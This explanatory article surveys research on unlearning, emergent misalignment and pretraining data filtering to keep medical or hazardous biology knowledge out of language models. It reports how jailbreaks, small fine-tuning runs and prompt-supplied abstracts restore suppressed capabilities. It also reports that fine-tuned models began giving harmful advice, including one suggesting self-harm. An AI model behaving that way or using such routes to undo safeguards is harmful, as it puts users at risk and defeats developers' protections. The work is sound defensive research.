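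When the researchers kept mathematics instead, the same OLMo model scored 71.5 on GSM8K, slightly above its original score, so the method does not make arithmetic especially fragile.

The forgetting was meant to block harmful requests, including jailbreaks, which are reworded to get past a model's refusals. In the medical version of OLMo-2-7B, the success rate of one set of jailbreaks fell from 29.2% to 0.3%. After conventional unlearning with 40,000 harmful examples, the rate was 42.1%. The rewording makes a harmful request look more like ordinary conversation to the model, which conventional unlearning leaves intact.

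However, when Sasaki and colleagues fine-tuned a treated model on just 400 examples of everyday instructions, the success rate of harmful requests rose to about 40%. They conclude that the method suppresses harmful capabilities without fully erasing them, and they recommend it only for models that nobody will fine-tune again.

Sasaki and colleagues also tested whether a developer could skip the general model. They took a network with the design of Llama-3.2-1B but random weights and trained it on the same 40,000 medical examples. It scored nearly 0% and answered medical questions with rows of commas or the word "the" repeated. A network trained on the mathematics examples did little better, producing stray numbers. They conclude that starting from a pretrained model is essential.

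This failure is weaker evidence than it appears, because 40,000 short exchanges are far too little text to learn English from, whatever the subject. A fairer test would train a new network on a whole library of medical writing. But the failure helps explain the quick recovery. If 40,000 examples couldn't teach an untrained network to write a sentence, 400 examples can't have taught the treated model everything it recovered, so most of the general model must still have been there.

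### A narrow change in behaviour

A related group of experiments concerns what models tend to do rather than what they can do. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) describes how this work began. Earlier that year, Betley and colleagues had fine-tuned language models to answer programming requests with code that contained hidden security flaws. The models then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code, and one suggested self-harm in reply to an everyday question. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The fine-tuning only made the models more likely to write such replies, which they could already do before it.

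A model could have fitted the training data equally well by writing insecure code and behaving normally otherwise. According to Kaczér and colleagues, Soligo and colleagues (2026) found that general bad behaviour is easier to learn than this narrower behaviour, because it takes a smaller change to the weights and is more stable.

An invented example shows how a smaller change can have a broader effect. Suppose a model's tendency to give bad advice is $3w_1 + w_2$ on finance questions and $3w_1$ on all others. The first weight responds to a strong signal in every question, and the second to a weaker signal found only in finance questions. Both weights start at zero, all the training examples are about finance, and training adjusts the weights to raise the tendency on these examples to 1.

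The gradient moves $w_1$ three times as fast as $w_2$, so training stops at $w_1 = 0.3$ and $w_2 = 0.1$. The tendency is then exactly 1 on finance questions and 0.9 on all others. The narrow solution, $w_1 = 0$ and $w_2 = 1$, fits the examples just as well, but the size of its change, $\sqrt{w_1^2 + w_2^2}$, is 1, compared with 0.32 for the solution that training finds. This is a small example of the red-car argument, because training on one subject never rewards the model for staying unchanged on the others.

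A developer can supply the missing reward by adding a penalty for change. Kaczér and colleagues used

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{CE}(\theta) + \lambda_{KL}\, D_{KL}(\theta, \theta_0),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{CE}$ is the ordinary loss on the training data. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model $\theta$ has moved from the original model $\theta_0$. It is zero when both give every next token the same probability, and it grows as their predictions diverge. Soligo and colleagues had already suppressed emergent misalignment with a penalty of this type.

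Kaczér and colleagues also tried mixing in ordinary, harmless exchanges, equal to 5% of the training data. They chose exchanges that the original model predicted well and deliberately misaligned models predicted badly. The table shows the percentage of bad answers from Qwen2.5-7B after training on four kinds of bad examples.

| Bad examples | General questions: plain training | With penalty | With mixed-in data | Same subject: plain training | With penalty | With mixed-in data |
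|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 51.6 | 25.7 | 52.8 |
| Legal advice | 25.3 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 22.7 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Medical advice | 19.8 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 51.7 | 35.8 | 52.4 |
| Security advice | 26.3 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 16.8 | 6.6 | 18.2 |

The penalty removed more than 90% of the bad behaviour on general questions, but also 31% to 62% of the behaviour the training was meant to produce. Kaczér and colleagues computed the penalty on the bad examples, so it limited the intended change as well as the spillover. The mixed-in data worked better and left the behaviour on the trained subject almost intact. In the invented example, a single question from outside finance with a target of 0 would likewise force $w_1$ to zero and leave only the narrow solution.

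So training can produce a narrow disposition, as long as something in the training represents what should stay the same, but the result may not last. Kaczér and colleagues report that the misalignment in Soligo and colleagues' work spread after only a little further training without the penalty.

Without any such addition, the narrow solution is hard to find. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained a larger Qwen model on risky financial advice and varied how the learning rate rose and fell during training, hoping for a narrower result. They looked for pairs of runs where one had both lower training loss and better behaviour on other questions. The differences shrank as they tested the models on more questions, which suggests the differences were mostly noise. In most of their other experiments, misalignment grew steadily as the training loss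 fell.

Some of this misalignment may have little to do with the bad examples. Zhang and colleagues also trained models on answers that people had written on a chemistry forum. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but even the most upvoted ones caused some. Fine-tuning of any kind may make a model forget some of its earlier safety training, which would explain part of the misalignment.

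The measurements are also in dispute. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that emergent misalignment depends heavily on minor features of the training data. In its experiments, a few good examples at first appeared to cure a misaligned model almost immediately, largely because of differences in answer length. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that scores change substantially with the judge and the threshold, and that the usual test doesn't distinguish misalignment from a general loss of capability. Kaczér and colleagues used a language model as the judge and ran each setting once, so a small figure such as the 4.0 for code is less trustworthy than the larger ones.

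These experiments are an imperfect guide to capabilities. Bad behaviour can spread to every subject at once because the model can already misbehave in all of them, and one shared change brings this out. Such a change may also bring out abilities that the model learned in pretraining but seldom shows, like the knowledge of law and biology that appeared after Hou and colleagues trained a model on mathematics. It cannot bring out an ability that the model has not yet learned.

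Kaczér and colleagues tested whether the same penalty interferes with learning new skills. They first swapped the meanings of the arithmetic signs, so that a plus sign might mean division. Ordinary fine-tuning raised scores on the three altered versions from about zero to between 30 and 38. With the penalty, the model learned none of them, although mixing in harmless exchanges did not interfere with learning. But when they trained the model to answer questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, its score rose from 0 to 41.6 without the penalty and to 44.6 with it. The penalty seems to block skills that contradict what the model already learned, but not skills that add to it.

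## Removing medicine while keeping biology

Sasaki and colleagues trained a network from scratch on medical text alone, and it never learned to write a sentence. The opposite approach is to pretrain a model on broad text with one subject left out. Rathi and Radford (2026) did this with medicine in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* and checked whether the models still learned biology.

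The researchers used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. They couldn't afford to train models large enough to have dangerous abilities, but quite small models can learn some medicine, and good exams already exist to test it. Biology was the subject closest to medicine that they wanted the models to retain.

The boundary between medicine and biology is partly a choice. Rathi and Radford counted whatever might be useful in a clinic as medicine, including symptoms, treatments, human physiology, virology, immunology and medical genetics. They kept other genetics and biochemistry, animal behaviour, psychology and public health. Their definition mostly follows the topics of the medical exams they used later, so virology is among the subjects to be forgotten, even though a virologist might consider it biology.

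### Medical words in harmless documents

Developers who filter training data usually keep or drop whole documents rather than single tokens (words or pieces of words). Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) filtered material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons this way in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*.

Documents rarely cover only one subject, though. One article in Rathi and Radford's data is about growing vegetables in water, but mentions salmonella and *E. coli* in passing. A developer filtering whole documents must either lose the farming text or keep some medical text. In the web pages Rathi and Radford used for training, only about 23% of documents had no medical tokens, and in 37% more than a tenth of the tokens were medical. Their document classifier marked 18% of documents as medical, but only half the tokens in those documents were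 medical. Document filtering therefore removed about as much non-medical text as medical text, and still missed brief mentions of medicine in other documents.

A model can learn some of a subject from passing mentions in its training data. In 2019, Radford and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on English documents. Some of these quoted a little French, and the model picked up basic French from them.

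### How to label the tokens

To filter medical tokens, a developer needs to know which tokens are medical, and nobody had a large set of labels for individual tokens. Rathi and Radford got them using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable subject. They used one with about 16,000 features that other researchers had built for Google's Gemma 2. One language model described what each feature responded to, and another picked out the medical ones. Rathi and Radford then discarded features with unreliable descriptions, leaving them with 600 medical features.

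A token counted as medical if at least two of these features responded to it very strongly (four standard deviations above their average). The label then spread to any neighbouring token that activated at least one of the features, and kept spreading until no more tokens qualified. This let the method capture all of "insert the catheter", although "insert" and "the" aren't medical words.

Running the autoencoder on all the training text would have taken too much compute, so the researchers used it to label a sample and trained a classifier that needs less compute on 8.2 million of the labelled tokens. The classifier needs the words on both sides of a token, because "virus" could belong to medicine or to computer security. The researchers therefore trained small language models in pairs, one processing text forwards and the other backwards, and fitted a simple classifier to their combined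 internal activity.

They scored the classifiers by

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

where the precision $P$ is the share of marked tokens that are medical, and the recall $R$ is the share of medical tokens that the classifier marks. The final version, with 224 million weights, scored 0.894 on web pages. A larger general-purpose model scored 0.812, so training small models specially for the job was both cheaper and better.

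### Skipping a token or hiding it

Rathi and Radford treated the marked tokens in two ways. The milder one, loss masking, leaves them out of the training loss:

$$L = -\sum_i m_i \log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}),$$

where $m_i$ is 0 if token $x_i$ is medical and 1 otherwise. The model never practises predicting medical tokens, but it still reads them when it predicts the tokens that follow. Take the invented sentence "The farm closed after salmonella made forty customers ill", with only "salmonella" marked. The model isn't trained to predict "salmonella", but it has the word in view when it predicts "customers", so it can still learn a little about what salmonella does.

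The stronger treatment, removal, also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model neither predicts the token nor receives it as input. The placeholder leaves a gap in the sentence.

*Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* (2026) includes a separate experiment that shows why this difference matters. The experiment replaced some tokens in the training text with wrong ones and masked the loss at exactly those positions. For one predictable type of replacement, masking repaired none of the damage to the model, because the wrong tokens were still in the input for every later prediction. Flagging the wrong tokens in the input, so that the model could learn to discount them, repaired about 40% of the damage. The experiment tested errors rather than an unwanted subject, but a model could learn medicine from masked tokens in the same way, because they also stay in its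 input.

### Measuring the loss of medicine in compute

The models in the main experiment had between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights. Rathi and Radford trained one series on the unfiltered web pages and three more with document filtering, loss masking and token removal, respectively. They measured each model's loss on papers from medicine, biology and other fields.

A rise in loss is hard to interpret by itself, so they converted it into training compute. Suppose a filtered model trained with $C_f$ arithmetic operations reaches a certain loss on medical text, and an unfiltered model needs only $C_b$ operations to reach the same loss. Then

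$$\text{compute slowdown} = \frac{C_f}{C_b}, \qquad \text{where } L_{\text{unfiltered}}(C_b) = L_{\text{filtered}}(C_f).$$

In an invented example, a filtered model trained with $7 \times 10^{20}$ operations predicts medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with $10^{17}$. The slowdown is 7,000. (The appendix to the paper writes the fraction the other way up.)

For the largest models, token removal caused a more than 7,000-fold slowdown, compared with about 30-fold for document filtering. Both slowdowns grew with model size. Bigger models learn more from the same kind of text, so an unfiltered model gains a lot of medical knowledge as it grows, while a filtered model gains much less.

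These ratios are easier to picture as model sizes. Rathi and Radford increased training text in proportion to the number of weights, so compute grew roughly with the square of the number of weights. A slowdown of 30 therefore corresponds to a model about 5.5 times smaller, and one of 7,000 to a model about 84 times smaller. On medical text, the 1.8-billion-weight model with document filtering was about as good as an unfiltered model with 330 million weights, which is still fairly capable. With token removal, it was about as good as an unfiltered model with 22 million. No unfiltered model in the main series was that small, so the figure of 7,000 seems to depend on extrapolating the trend below 61 million weights and may not be very precise.

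The slowdown of 7,000 is a ratio of compute, so it also doesn't mean that the model is 7,000 times worse at medicine. If loss falls as a power of compute, $L \propto C^{-\alpha}$, then a slowdown of $S$ multiplies the loss by $S^{\alpha}$. With an invented exponent of 0.1, a slowdown of 7,000 multiplies the loss by 2.4, and a slowdown of 30 multiplies it by 1.4. The two kinds of filtering therefore differ much less in loss than in slowdown.

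### Exams and questions about health

Loss masking removes the loss on medical text from training, so measuring that loss is a slightly unfair test of the method. Rathi and Radford therefore also tested their largest models on multiple-choice exams, after some training on general reading and science questions. The filtered models scored around chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the American medical licensing exam. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology and had no effect on scores in other sciences or the humanities.

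The researchers had hoped to give smaller models the same exams, but even the unfiltered ones had too little medical knowledge for their scores to be meaningful. The exam results therefore come from only one model size, which is not far above the point where the exams stop giving useful scores.

They also asked the models questions that people often type into search engines, and had a larger language model judge the answers. Token filtering made the answers ten times less likely to be correct according to the paper's text, or up to twenty times according to the figure caption. The answers were also several times less likely to be fluent or relevant, but the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on ordinary requests.

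Some mistakes suggest how the models handled unfamiliar words. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the token-filtered models wrote about low temperatures. One attributed botulism to bullying and social media. Another answered that lung cancer can be cured and recommended regular lung cleaning.

### Putting the medicine back

In the relearning test, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned each model on medical papers and counted the tokens it needed to match the unfiltered model's loss on such papers. They compared these models with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a trained model's internal response to the domain it is meant to forget.

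RMU initially produced the highest medical loss, about three times that of token removal, but the loss fell sharply after a few steps of fine-tuning. At 1.8 billion weights, undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, undoing loss masking took 3 times as many, and undoing token removal took 13 times as many.

The result for RMU depends heavily on the comparison model. The RMU model relearned medicine with two thirds of the training that the document-filtered model needed. If the document-filtered model had never learned medicine, this would mean that RMU had removed most of the capability, but that model's training data still contained many passing mentions of medicine. The token-removal model is closer to one that never learned the subject. The RMU model needed only 8% as much training as the token-removal model, so most of its medical capability was evidently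 still there.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, ran a similar experiment with models of up to 1.03 billion weights, and the filtered models needed little training to catch up. The largest document-filtered model caught up after about 100,000 tokens of medical papers, and the token-filtered model after 230,000. The second amount is perhaps the length of two novels, and about one ninety-thousandth of the model's pretraining text.

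That is hard to reconcile with a slowdown in the thousands, unless the test exaggerates the recovery, which it probably does. The models had learned from web pages, and medical papers have their own layout and phrasing. A model can lower its loss by learning these without learning much medicine, which can offset its still poor predictions of words such as drug names. Exams after fine-tuning would be a better check than loss on more papers of the same kind.

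Glarou and Jaggi also tried to make medical knowledge harder to restore. They filtered out medical documents, then used some of them once every 50 training steps to push the weights in the direction that made the model's predictions of medical text worse. With this method, the largest model needed 2.09 million tokens to catch up, about 20 times as many as with document filtering alone, but still only 0.01% of its pretraining. They trained each model only once, so the multiple could be different in another run.

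Models that read protein sequences instead of sentences have the same weakness. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) left viral proteins out of the training data. As in the medical experiments, filtering reduced performance on the excluded domain more in larger models and barely changed predictions for other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing data restored nearly all the lost performance, and the computing cost about $80 for the largest model, which had 3 billion weights.

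The results conflict in one respect. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed a smaller share of their pretraining compute to recover, while Maiwald and colleagues found that the share of tokens grew. The two groups measured shares of different totals, which may explain some of the disagreement. Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of data, whereas Rathi and Radford gave larger models more, so their share could fall even if the absolute amount of fine-tuning stayed level. That amount stayed nearly level in Glarou and Jaggi's runs with token filtering, where the largest model was nine times the size of the smallest but needed less than one and a half times as much fine-tuning.

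### Teaching a filtered model to refuse

A developer would want a model without dangerous knowledge to decline dangerous questions instead of making up answers. It seems that a model has to know a subject to recognise questions about it. Earlier work on toxic language supports this, since models with less of it in their training data were harder to train to respond well to it.

Rathi and Radford tested this by fine-tuning their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary requests, then trying them on new examples of both. The model trained with token removal refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The model trained with loss masking refused slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

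The proposed explanation is that a model trained with medical content filtered out only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones, which is easy. Toxic language is different because it consists mostly of familiar words in an unpleasant arrangement. If this explanation is right, a filtered model should also be bad at telling one unfamiliar subject from another. In small models, token filtering did make simple classifiers fitted to the internal activity worse at separating neurology from infectious disease, though they could still separate medical text from other text about as well as before. A developer could probably teach such a model to refuse all medical questions, but probably not to answer questions about the brain while refusing those about viruses.

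These refusals are a disposition, which someone with access to the weights could train away. Doing so would not restore the missing knowledge, so the two safeguards work well together.

### Mistakes in the labels

Even the best classifier was wrong about 11% of the time, by the standard of the autoencoder's labels. To see how much such errors matter, Rathi and Radford flipped some of its labels at random. If the classifier's accuracy is $a$ and each label flips with probability $r$, the error rate becomes

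$$1 - a(1-r) - r(1-a),$$

because a label is correct if it was right and didn't flip, or was wrong and did. With $a = 0.89$, flipping one label in ten raises the error rate from 11% to about 19%. The first few extra errors made filtering much less effective, and further errors mattered less and less. If the trend also holds in the other direction, a classifier with fewer errors than theirs would filter considerably better.

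A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by setting it to mark any text that has even a small chance of being medical. This removes nearly all the medicine and a lot of harmless text. A large enough model can still learn the other subjects from what remains, though somewhat less well. Rathi and Radford tried thresholds that removed up to half of all tokens, and the stricter ones separated medicine from the other subjects better as the models grew.

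The labels needn't be very fine, either. Classifiers trained on labels for whole sentences or documents were only slightly worse at marking single tokens. A larger token classifier trained on a weaker one's labels outperformed the weaker one, which didn't happen with document classifiers. This could matter for dangerous subjects, where good labels may be scarce. The labels in this study came from models far more capable than the ones the researchers were training, and a company building the most capable model of its time wouldn't have that advantage.

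Waiting until 40% of the way through pretraining to mask the medical tokens made filtering about ten times less effective. Rathi and Radford suggest that a company could use this to train a filtered model for the public, then add the missing subject later for trusted users without retraining from scratch.

### Skills and larger models

The classifier flags tokens *about* medicine, which aren't always the tokens that make a model better at medicine. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that some influential text will look harmless. This matters most for skills, which a model can pick up from text on almost any subject. Exams like the ones they used depend heavily on recalled facts, so filtering's success on them is weak evidence that it could remove a skill. It is also weak evidence that filtering would work for a dangerous subject in which the hard part is practical problem-solving.

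They also warn that the trend with size could reverse. A much more capable model might learn a subject from the few examples that slip past the filter, or from a textbook that a user puts in the prompt. Training has shown no sign of a reversal so far. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) compared filtered and unfiltered models with up to 5 billion weights, nearly three times the size of Rathi and Radford's largest. As the models grew, the gap between them kept widening on the removed subjects and stayed small on the others. But 5 billion weights is small for a commercial model, and this trend doesn't cover what a model can learn from its prompt.

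### How much biology went with the medicine

The slight dip in Rathi and Radford's biology scores may understate the damage. Before measuring loss on biology papers, they removed the medical documents, then the medical tokens from the rest. This cleanly tests whether the model kept *non-medical* biology. But real biology papers mention diseases and drugs, and someone using the model to read them would need it to understand those words.

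Glarou and Jaggi found a larger effect. They measured the models' loss on the correct answers to medical and biology exam questions. Loss can reveal changes too small to alter a model's choice of answer. The table shows how much each kind of filtering raised the loss above the unfiltered model's. The percentages, calculated from their results, compare the rise in biology with the rise in medicine.

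| Model size (weights) | Document filtering: medicine | Document filtering: biology | Token filtering: medicine | Token filtering: biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 1.39 | 0.49 (35%) | 2.39 | 0.80 (33%) |
| 224 million | 1.24 | 0.30 (24%) | 2.47 | 0.61 (25%) |
| 521 million | 1.37 | 0.40 (29%) | 2.61 | 0.72 (28%) |
| 1.03 billion | 1.27 | 0.44 (35%) | 3.04 | 1.01 (33%) |

Token filtering did about twice as much harm as document filtering to both medicine and biology, so by this measure it was stronger but no more precise. Rathi and Radford compared the two methods at many thresholds and found that token filtering harmed biology less for the same loss of medicine. These results don't refute that finding, because Glarou and Jaggi used one threshold for document filtering, and a stricter one might have harmed biology more than the table suggests. Other subjects were almost unaffected,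 with a rise of only 0.12 for the largest token-filtered model.

The added suppression was more selective. In the largest model, it raised the loss on medical answers by 4.09 and on biology answers by 0.59, or 14% as much.

The boundary between medicine and biology looks worse on running text. At 113 million weights, document filtering raised the loss on biology abstracts 1.3 to 1.4 times as much as it raised the loss on medical papers. Some of this may be because the filter removes the biology in medical documents along with the medicine. But when Glarou and Jaggi added suppression and confined it to the medical tokens, the loss on biology abstracts still rose at least as much as the loss on medical papers. Biologists and doctors write about many of the same cells, proteins and diseases, so a model that has read less about them in medical documents has less information for predicting text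 about them in biology papers.

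## Leaving hazardous biology out of the training data

Rathi and Radford chose medicine because their models were too small to know anything dangerous. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) studied hazardous knowledge more directly. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, one on ordinary data and others on data without documents about biological threats. Most of the researchers worked at EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory that publishes its models, or at the UK AI Security Institute.

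They were mainly interested in open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. A company that keeps its weights private can screen dangerous questions and cut off the people who ask them. A developer can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, and a few hundred steps of fine-tuning can usually undo the safeguards added after pretraining.

O'Brien and colleagues measured knowledge of the forget domain with WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-option questions written by experts. The questions cover facts that are harmless in themselves but related to biological weapons, which the researchers call proxy knowledge. A high score doesn't show that a model could help someone build a weapon, since that would also take practical skill. But a model that knows none of these facts would probably be little help in building one.

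### A word list and a classifier

The main training set contained about 410 million web documents, so the filter had to use little compute per document. Its first stage checked each document against a list of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had picked out of about 15,000 research papers on the forget domain. This lookup needed almost no compute because it didn't use a neural network. About 92% of documents contained fewer than two of the terms and stayed in the training data without further checks.

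On a test set of research papers and web pages, the list caught 98% of the documents that belonged to the forget domain, but only 44% of the documents it caught belonged there. The second stage was therefore a small classifier, fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled documents, which reviewed the documents the list caught. It split long documents into chunks and rejected the whole document if any chunk scored above 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1. O'Brien and colleagues set the threshold this low because they preferred losing harmless text to keeping hazardous text. With a threshold of 0.5, the two stages together would have removed less than 1% of the web documents.

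The full pipeline increased the compute needed to train a model by 0.83%. Generating synthetic documents to train the classifier accounted for about half of that increase, and the filtering itself added about 0.25%.

Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of a mixture with more science and exam-style questions. The strict filter used the word list alone in both phases and dropped every document it caught, which was 8.4% of the first phase and 9.4% of the second. The milder filter added the classifier in the second phase and dropped 5.0% of the documents there. The researchers replaced the dropped text with other documents or repeated some of the remaining text, so every model trained on the same number of tokens.

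### Scores after filtering

Clever guessing can raise scores on multiple-choice tests. On WMDP-Bio, always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the questions right. O'Brien and colleagues therefore gave three larger models the options without the questions, and removed the 405 questions that all three still answered correctly, leaving 868. In a second version of the test, they give the model each question without the list of options and compare the probability it assigns to each answer.

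| Test | Chance | Unfiltered | Milder filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, options shown | 25 | 43.0 | 34.0 | 35.4 |
| WMDP-Bio, options hidden | 25 | 36.3 | 26.8 | 24.4 |
| MMLU (academic and professional subjects) | 25 | 44.9 | 44.8 | 43.2 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 50 | 76.4 | 76.9 | 75.7 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 0 | 47.1 | 54.1 | 47.3 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 25 | 55.8 | 55.8 | 55.9 |

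EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account of the same work, describes the filtered models as close to random chance on WMDP-Bio, which is true only when the answer options are hidden. When the options are shown, the model with the milder filter keeps half of its above-chance score and the one with the strict filter keeps 58%.

Some of the filtered models' remaining accuracy probably comes from guessing. The overall scores of the three larger models imply that they still got between 27% and 34% of the remaining 868 questions right without reading them. Guessing can therefore score somewhat above 25%, and the filtered models' scores of 34% and 35% may reflect only a little knowledge beyond that. Unfamiliarity with exams doesn't explain their low scores, because further training on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents raised the filtered and unfiltered models by the same 2 points.

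The general scores hardly changed, apart from a 7-point rise on LAMBADA. Removing text about viruses can't in itself make a model better at finishing a story, so the rise must come from the replacement documents or from chance. O'Brien and colleagues trained one model per filter, so small differences, such as the strict filter's loss of 1.7 points on MMLU, are hard to interpret.

### Fine-tuning on the missing subject

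For the relearning test, the researchers fine-tuned the models on two passes through 24,453 papers from the forget domain, which took about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The test favored an attacker because WMDP-Bio includes exam questions drawn from papers in this collection. The filtered models improved but still scored below the unfiltered model at the end of fine-tuning.

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to scramble its processing of the topic it is meant to forget. The unfiltered model with circuit breaking returned to its old scores after a small amount of fine-tuning. It also recovered when the researchers fine-tuned it on ordinary encyclopedia text with no special connection to biology. That text can't have taught the model the answers, so circuit breaking had only suppressed them. Fine-tuning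 the filtered models on the same text didn't change their scores, as one would expect if the knowledge was missing.

Glarou and Jaggi's filtered models caught up on medicine after 100,000 to 230,000 tokens, while those of O'Brien and colleagues still hadn't caught up after more than a thousand times as many. The models and subjects differ, but the most likely reason for the gap is that Glarou and Jaggi measured loss instead of exam scores. This supports the suspicion that loss exaggerates how much a model has relearned.

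Whether 305 million tokens is a lot depends on the attacker. It is about 1/1,800 of the amount used in the models' original training, and each run took 17 hours on two graphics processors. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run a hundred steps of fine-tuning could easily run several thousand more. They think good data would be harder to get. The WMDP datasets and tests, which are a harmless proxy for dangerous material, cost more than $200,000 to make, and the dangerous material itself should be harder to compile. It is unknown how well an attacker would do with poorer data, or how much better a more skilful attack would do with the same data. EleutherAI therefore claims that filtered models resist tampering, not that they can withstand any amount of it.

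The researchers also tried to strengthen the filter by adding false biology to the second phase of training. This slightly slowed relearning on one version of the test but often raised scores for hazardous biology on others. They suspect that biological-sounding text, even when wrong, made the models better at guessing.

### Facts supplied in the prompt

The main weakness of filtering appeared when O'Brien and colleagues gave the models the missing information. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of papers in the forget domain, meant to be hard for a non-expert but trivial for anyone who had the abstract. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts, but did almost as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included the relevant one.

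Answering a question from an abstract requires a different capability than answering it from memory. The model has to find the relevant sentence, work out what it implies and match it to one of the options. A biology filter can't remove this skill, because a model can learn it from text on any subject. The filtered models therefore lacked biology knowledge but could still use it when an abstract supplied it, much as the models in the reversal experiments could use a fact in the prompt that they couldn't recall from training.

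Circuit breaking had the opposite strengths. Models treated with it did badly even when given the abstract, because circuit breaking disrupts how a model processes the subject, whatever the source of the facts. But fine-tuning removes this protection. None of the models, including those with both safeguards, withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied abstract.

A non-expert could answer the test's questions by reading the abstract, so success shows only that the model can read. Neither this test nor WMDP-Bio shows whether a filtered model could plan an experiment or work out why one had failed. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that someone who can supply the right passage could read it themselves. The concern is greater for a model that can search for material on its own and interpret it better than the user can.

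Filtering seems even less effective at changing a model's dispositions. O'Brien and colleagues tested two small models from another group, one of them trained on data without toxic and harmful text. That model was only slightly harder to fine-tune into complying with harmful requests, and it was much easier to get to comply by putting a few examples in the prompt. The researchers suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for behaviour that requires no precise knowledge.

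### The results from Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's study of document filtering, which covered more than biological weapons, came out in the same month. Chen and colleagues trained models of an undisclosed "medium" size. Filtering lowered the score on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chance is 25%, so two thirds of the above-chance score remained. O'Brien and colleagues' two filters left 54% and 58% of the above-chance score on the full WMDP-Bio test, so the studies are closer on this measure than their summaries suggest. However, the score of Anthropic's model had much less room to fall, since it began less than 9 points above chance.

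Chen and colleagues also found that a classifier can score well on test documents and still filter training data poorly. They tried six ways of detecting hazardous text. The most accurate was to give Claude 3.5 Sonnet a written definition of harmful content, which scored an $F_1$ of 0.96 on a set of synthetic documents. A much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94. Sonnet was too expensive to run on all the training data, so the researchers tried it as a second check after the small model. This combination slightly raised the hazardous score, while the small model alone lowered it. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the synthetic documents.

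When the filter was too aggressive, performance fell most in harmless chemistry and biology. At the threshold Chen and colleagues chose, performance didn't drop significantly in these or any other harmless subjects. They didn't test how easily fine-tuning would restore the hazardous knowledge, but listed this as future work.

OpenAI's results were less encouraging. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the pretraining data of these two open-weight models, using filters built for GPT-4o. It also cut several biology datasets by about half, according to Wallace, Watkins and colleagues' *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). To look for an effect, Wallace and colleagues trained away the refusals of the larger gpt-oss model and of o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability that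 hadn't had the same cut, and then compared the two. The models did about equally well on biology, and they concluded that filtering "did not lead to easy wins".

O'Brien, in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, finds it hard to square this with the positive results from his own group and Anthropic. One difference is that halving a dataset is a much weaker intervention than removing all of it. A fact that would have appeared in twenty documents still appears in ten, which may be enough for a model to learn it. The comparison with o4-mini mainly tests this halving and doesn't establish what the hazard filter achieved. The two models may also differ in many other ways, whereas O'Brien and colleagues changed only the data. Wallace and colleagues also suggest a more hopeful reading, that if more biology text makes so little difference, an attacker may gain little by giving gpt-oss more of it.

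A company could settle the question by training two copies of a large model, one with the filter and one without. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who had the original idea for *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (*Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025) that the big laboratories could certainly afford such work but are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining.

### Whether filtering holds in larger models

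Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for hazardous biology in a language model with more than 6.9 billion weights. O'Brien and colleagues' models were also weak for their size. The researchers stopped training at 550 billion tokens, when the unfiltered model was scoring above 50% on the full WMDP-Bio test. OLMo-2, an open model of about the same size trained on far more data, scored 67%.

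The closest evidence from 2026 is favourable but comes from smaller models. Rathi and Radford, working on medicine, and Roland and colleagues, using models with up to 5 billion weights, found that filtered models fell further behind unfiltered ones as both grew. Yet *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, published in August 2026, still describes it as unclear whether larger models need more extensive filtering.

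Rathi and Radford warn that a much more capable model might learn from the few documents that slip past a filter. The word list missed about 2% of the relevant documents in its test. At that rate, a training set with 100,000 of them would still contain about 2,000 after filtering. A larger model might also infer withheld facts from harmless text, which even a perfect filter would not prevent.

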